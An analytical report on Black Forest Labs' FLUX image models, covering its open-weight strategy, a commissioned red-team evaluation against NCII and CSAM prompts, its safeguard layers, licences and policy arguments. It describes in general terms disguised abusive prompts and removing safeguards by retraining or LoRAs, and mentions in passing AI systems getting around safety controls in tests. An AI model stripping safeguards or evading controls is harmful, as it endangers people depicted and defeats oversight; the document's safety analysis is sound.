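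In the launch post, the company called its approach "open core". In ordinary software, the term usually means that the central program is open source and the developer sells extra features. FLUX works almost the other way round. The company keeps the base model private and releases free models derived from it, which are more like reduced versions of the core.

The strategy also depends on dev staying ahead of other downloadable models. In the company's own comparisons, which VentureBeat reported, FLUX.2 dev won 66.6% of its text-to-image match-ups, against 51.3% for Qwen-Image, a Chinese open-weight model. If a rival matched dev and allowed free commercial use, few businesses would pay for a licence. Sacra lists this among the main risks to the company's prices.

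### Whether FLUX is open

Critics have a good case against calling dev "open". The European Open Source AI Index found no list of training data and no training code for FLUX.2 dev, and outsiders cannot reproduce the model without them. People must request access on Hugging Face to download the weights, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has not approved the licence.

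Black Forest Labs' short *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) lists broad categories of data, such as material acquired privately from third parties, synthetic data and data from users. The list names no suppliers or collections, so an artist could not use it to find out whether the company had trained on their work.

In the FLUX.2 post, Black Forest Labs calls dev "open-weight" and reserves "open-source" for klein. Rombach made the same distinction between dev and schnell at Slush. The company's broader defence is that selling its strongest models makes "open innovation sustainable" and allows it to keep releasing others. Stability AI's history gives this argument some support, since a company that runs out of money stops publishing models. This is a good reason to charge businesses for dev, but it does not explain why the company withholds its training data even for schnell, which it gives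 away for any use.

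## The safety case for open weights in 2026 and its critics

In the model card for Kontext, its 2025 editing model, Black Forest Labs reported good safety results but gave no failure rates. The company's post *Capable, Open, and Safe* (24 February 2026) gave more information, comparing FLUX.2 with other developers' open-weight models on two kinds of abuse, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

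### The Cinder evaluation

The company had an outside firm, Cinder, attack five open-weight models before it released them. One was FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion parameters. The other four belonged to the klein series, which the company had promised in November 2025. The series has a base and a distilled version at both 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of the models, so the company could see how each round of training changed the results. It also ran the same tests on leading open-weight models from other firms.

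The tests used about 3,800 prompts, including both open and disguised requests for forbidden material. If a model could edit pictures, Cinder also tried to make it turn ordinary photographs into abusive ones.

Human labellers judged the results. For NCII, they looked at whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. Consent isn't visible in a picture, so the test measured whether a model would undress an identifiable person, regardless of consent. That is a sensible substitute, since the model can't check for consent either. For CSAM, the labellers used criteria based on legal definitions. They also recorded how a model had avoided producing the material, such as by ignoring part of the prompt or cropping the picture, and the company used this to improve its training.

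The five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs' extra training against abuse had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The klein models had the fewest, which mattered because the company expected more people to run them at home than any of its other models.

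These differences are large, and few developers of image models have published anything comparable. But Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and published the results itself, and it left out the most important figure, how often each model failed. Its chart shows failure rates only relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. The claimed tenfold difference could therefore describe very different products. If Hunyuan failed against 500 of 1,000 attacks, a model with a tenth of its failures would fail against 50, but if Hunyuan failed against 50, the better model would fail against 5.

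A low failure rate offers less protection when a model runs on a home computer than when it runs on a server. Suppose a model fails on 5 attacks in 1,000 and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 200 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The operator of a hosted service might notice the attempts and block the account long before then, but no one monitors attempts on a downloaded model.

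The comparison with other models was also uneven, because Cinder tested models that could both generate and edit pictures on both tasks, and the rest on only one. The company compared FLUX.2 only with other open-weight models. That comparison shows whether FLUX.2 is safer than what people can already download, but not how much safer it would have been on a server.

Cinder did not measure what happens when someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards, which is the most serious gap in its tests and one that Black Forest Labs acknowledged. One way to do this is with a LoRA, a small file of additional weights that changes what a model draws. The company expects such retraining to be harder with its models than with others, but the tests provide no evidence for this.

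### Four layers of safeguards

Black Forest Labs described its protections as four layers. They differ a great deal in how well they survive a download.

| Layer | What the company does | What remains after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes several kinds of nude and pornographic pictures, and known CSAM, from the training data | The gaps in the model's knowledge, until someone fills them with new training |
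| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further so that it does not produce NCII or CSAM | The trained behaviour, until someone trains it away |
| Licences and filters | Forbids misuse, supplies filters, and requires them for its most capable open-weight models | The licence's legal force; the filters work only if the user runs them |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse, asks websites to remove material, bans users | Some reach over public websites, none over private computers |

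Filtering the training data is probably the more durable of the two safeguards built into the weights. A model that has seen few nude pictures has to be taught what they look like, which takes data and computing power. Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model not to draw something it may already be able to draw, and undoing that could take less work. But filtering cannot be enough alone. The company pointed out that a model can combine harmless things it has learned into an unlawful picture.

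The company has far more control when its models run on its own servers. It also filters hate, gore and depictions of self-harm there, attaches data identifying each picture as AI-generated, and has a reporting relationship with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Developers who run the open-weight models get filters and links to the labelling standard, but they have to set up the filters and labelling themselves.

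Cinder's later tests suggested that ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. This is useful to a business that wants to run FLUX.2 responsibly, but it offers no protection against someone who downloads the model to make abusive pictures, because that person will leave the filters off.

### Why the klein models have two licences

After the tests, Black Forest Labs released both 4-billion-parameter klein models under Apache 2.0. It released dev and both 9-billion-parameter klein models under a non-commercial licence. Under the *FLUX Non-Commercial License*, anyone who gets a copy of a larger klein model from another user receives permission directly from the company.

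The company said the tests informed its decision to release the models, but the tests do not explain the split between licences very well. The company singled out the whole klein series, not just the smaller models, as having the fewest vulnerabilities. If it had given the freer licence to models for being low-risk, the 9-billion-parameter models should have been strong candidates. They may have done worse than the 4-billion-parameter models, but the company did not say so. In any case, a non-commercial licence does not stop an abuser from downloading either size.

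A better safety argument for the stricter licence is that it lets the company require filters and gives it legal grounds to act against a website that builds an undressing service on the model. Apache 2.0 does neither, so the third layer of protection is weakest for the 4-billion-parameter models. But a licence can forbid abuse and still allow commercial use, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022. Safety could therefore explain why Black Forest Labs wanted conditions on its stronger models, but not why it required businesses to pay.

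Revenue easily explains that part. The smaller klein models attract developers and the larger ones are good enough to sell, which fits the sales funnel Rombach described at Slush three months earlier.

### Rombach's argument to governments

Rombach argued for openness at the G7 summit in June 2026, where he spoke to leaders including Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen. According to the text published by Black Forest Labs, he said visual models would soon be critical economic infrastructure, and that open models let businesses build their own AI systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies". He called open technology vital for transparency, competition and strategic independence.

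He also told the leaders that people could misuse or modify open models to make "deeply harmful content" and that released models were difficult to withdraw. He asked governments for safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted regulation, and welcomed new laws against sexual deepfakes in the US, the EU and Britain. He warned that a "climate of fear" around open technology would leave the world dependent on a few firms.

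Rombach offered the tenfold result as evidence that a model can be both open and responsible. He left out the post's main caveat, that nobody had measured how well the safeguards withstood modification, although he had just named modification as one of the dangers. His argument about renting also applies to his own company, which keeps its best models behind an API. The klein models released under Apache 2.0 fit his description much better.

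Rombach went further in an interview in late September, when some industry leaders were calling for slower development after AI systems had got around safety controls in tests. He said open weights make AI more transparent and safer, according to 葉 (2026), *德國AI新創籲歐洲樂觀迎發展 開放模型兼顧安全與創新*, a Chinese-language summary of the Kuwait Times version. He thought it fundamentally wrong for a few companies to control such an important technology, because effective oversight would then be difficult. He considered stupidity the main thing that could destroy humanity. *Startuolis*, from the Lithuanian news site 15min, led with his warning that Europe would fall further behind unless it became more optimistic about AI.

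The point about oversight has some force, because anyone can test a downloaded model without asking its developer, which makes comparisons like Cinder's easier. But when someone finds a fault in an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Openness makes some dangers easier to discover, but Rombach's claim that it increases safety leaves out that it also makes them harder to correct.

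The claim about independence is also incomplete. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It also notes that Europe hosts only 5 to 6 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75 percent in the US. Free weights don't supply the computers needed to run or train models. The shortage of computing power matters less for a small image model on an office computer than for the large systems CFG mainly has in mind, so Black Forest Labs may have a better claim to help with independence than a developer of giant language models.

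### What the company wants from the law

Ben Brooks, who leads public policy at Black Forest Labs, has set out the company's positions in more detail than Rombach. He first contacted the founders when a US congresswoman was urging the White House to use export controls against Stable Diffusion. In *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, a podcast from a16z, one of the company's investors, he said restricting access to general-purpose technology should be "a measure of last resort". He objected to licences for model developers, export controls on weights, and broad liability for what other people do with a model.

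He and Adam Chen, who heads the legal team, want the developer to deal with CSAM and NCII in the model itself. Brooks said these risks need little context to recognise. Other harms depend more on how people use a picture. Chen gave the example of violence, which a video game studio may need and a maker of personalised children's books won't want. The company therefore tries to remove what is clearly illegal and leaves the rest to its customers.

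This is a reasonable division of work, but it leaves political deception largely to others. The February tests did not cover it, even though Grok had produced fake pictures of ballot fraud with FLUX.1 in 2024. A picture of someone stuffing a ballot box may be satire or deception depending on the caption. A rule built into the weights would therefore work badly, but it is the only kind a developer can enforce when someone uses a downloaded model.

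Brooks generally supports laws that make developers disclose their risk assessments and test results. He is much more wary of laws that set an acceptable level of risk, because closed developers can meet such a limit more easily. He called comparing the two kinds of developer "apples to oranges". But if a law is meant to prevent sexual deepfakes, it matters that releasing a model's weights makes them harder to prevent. If open-weight developers struggle to meet a limit, the limit may be badly designed, or their models may be riskier.

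He also argued that if American and European developers stop releasing open weights, people around the world will build on Chinese models, with the values and weaknesses those models contain. To show how much demand there is, he said FLUX models had been downloaded 50 million times, out of more than 400 million downloads for everything the team has released. The Cinder results support his point about weaknesses, since the Chinese models in the comparison had far more vulnerabilities. They don't show that developers choose FLUX instead of those models, and many may download both.

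### The case against open weights

Much of the opposing case rests on facts that Black Forest Labs accepts. Brooks said that with enough data, computing power and expertise, people can "start to unwind some of those safeguards". The company also says it cannot fully withdraw a model if someone finds a vulnerability after release.

Removing the safeguards may be difficult, but only one person has to manage it. Once that person shares the altered weights or a LoRA, anyone who can download a file can use them, so the average user's inability to retrain a model provides little protection. The release is also permanent, although the developer decides on it knowing only the attacks discovered by then. Someone may find an easier way to remove the safeguards a year later, when millions of copies are in circulation.

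The risk also falls mostly on people who don't benefit. A designer who saves money with a free model has chosen to use it, but a woman has no such choice when someone uses one to make a nude image from her photograph.

Black Forest Labs replies that some risk will always remain and that the model is only one place to reduce it. Brooks pointed to the websites that distribute abusive pictures, the people who make them and the powers available to the police. He noted that the US had made NCII a federal crime only the year before. The company also says Hugging Face and CivitAI, another site for sharing models, are getting better at removing LoRAs made to produce such pictures.

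This reply works well for public businesses. An undressing service has to advertise, take payments and keep a website running, so platforms and police can act against it. The reply works less well for a teenager who makes a picture of a classmate and sends it to a few friends. By the time anyone reports the picture, the harm has happened. Criminal law may deter some people, but it doesn't replace a well-run server's refusal to generate the picture.

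The company's other defence is that its models add little risk when worse ones are already free to download. This is persuasive for a single release, especially if the new model resists abuse better than its rivals. It is weaker if every developer uses it, because each release becomes part of the baseline that the next developer cites. The abilities available to an abuser then keep growing, even though no single release seems to change much. The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay in place. If people can easily remove them from a more capable model, that model may be more useful to an abuser than the less safe ones already available.

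API-only models are not safe by default, as Grok showed, but a company that neglects the safeguards on its server can fix them later. The case for releasing weights would be much stronger if Black Forest Labs published how much time, data and money it takes to undo its safeguards. An outside team could measure this for each model before release, which would address the critics' main objection.

### FLUX 3 and the Kommunity License

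Black Forest Labs kept Kontext's release order for FLUX 3, a model family that learns from images, video and audio together. FLUX 3 Image came first. At the start of October 2026, gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported that open weights would follow within weeks.

The weights that followed on 15 October were for a smaller model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced two downloadable versions, a base version for retraining and a distilled version for speed. The model has 5.6 billion parameters and can combine up to 10 reference pictures. In its most compact formats it runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory, about a third of what FLUX.1 dev's parameters alone took up at full size, so far more people can run it at home. It is also available through the API, from $0.009 a picture.

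In the company's own tests of generating pictures from text, FLUX 3 Image Klein scored 91 Elo points higher than the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its picture about 63 percent of the time. In those tests it also beat FLUX.2 pro, which the company had offered only through its API in November 2025, so anyone could download a better model less than 11 months later. The delay makes commercial sense because an API-only model can earn a lot of money in that time. It only postpones misuse, which helps if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards. The Cinder figures from February are for FLUX.2 and can't be relied on for the new model.

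The company released Klein under its own new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, instead of the Apache 2.0 licence it had used for schnell and the smallest FLUX.2 models. Unlike Apache 2.0, a custom licence allows the company to decide which businesses may use the model, what they must pay and whether they must run filters. Move the Needle reported that businesses could run Klein on their own infrastructure, but they could also do this with dev, which has a non-commercial licence. A business therefore needs to check that the Kommunity License permits its intended use before it builds anything on Klein.

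On 3 December the company followed with FLUX 3.1 Image, which makes or edits a picture in about three seconds. Black Forest Labs offers the model through its API, and invites other companies to license FLUX weights and adapt them to their own products with help from its engineers (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).
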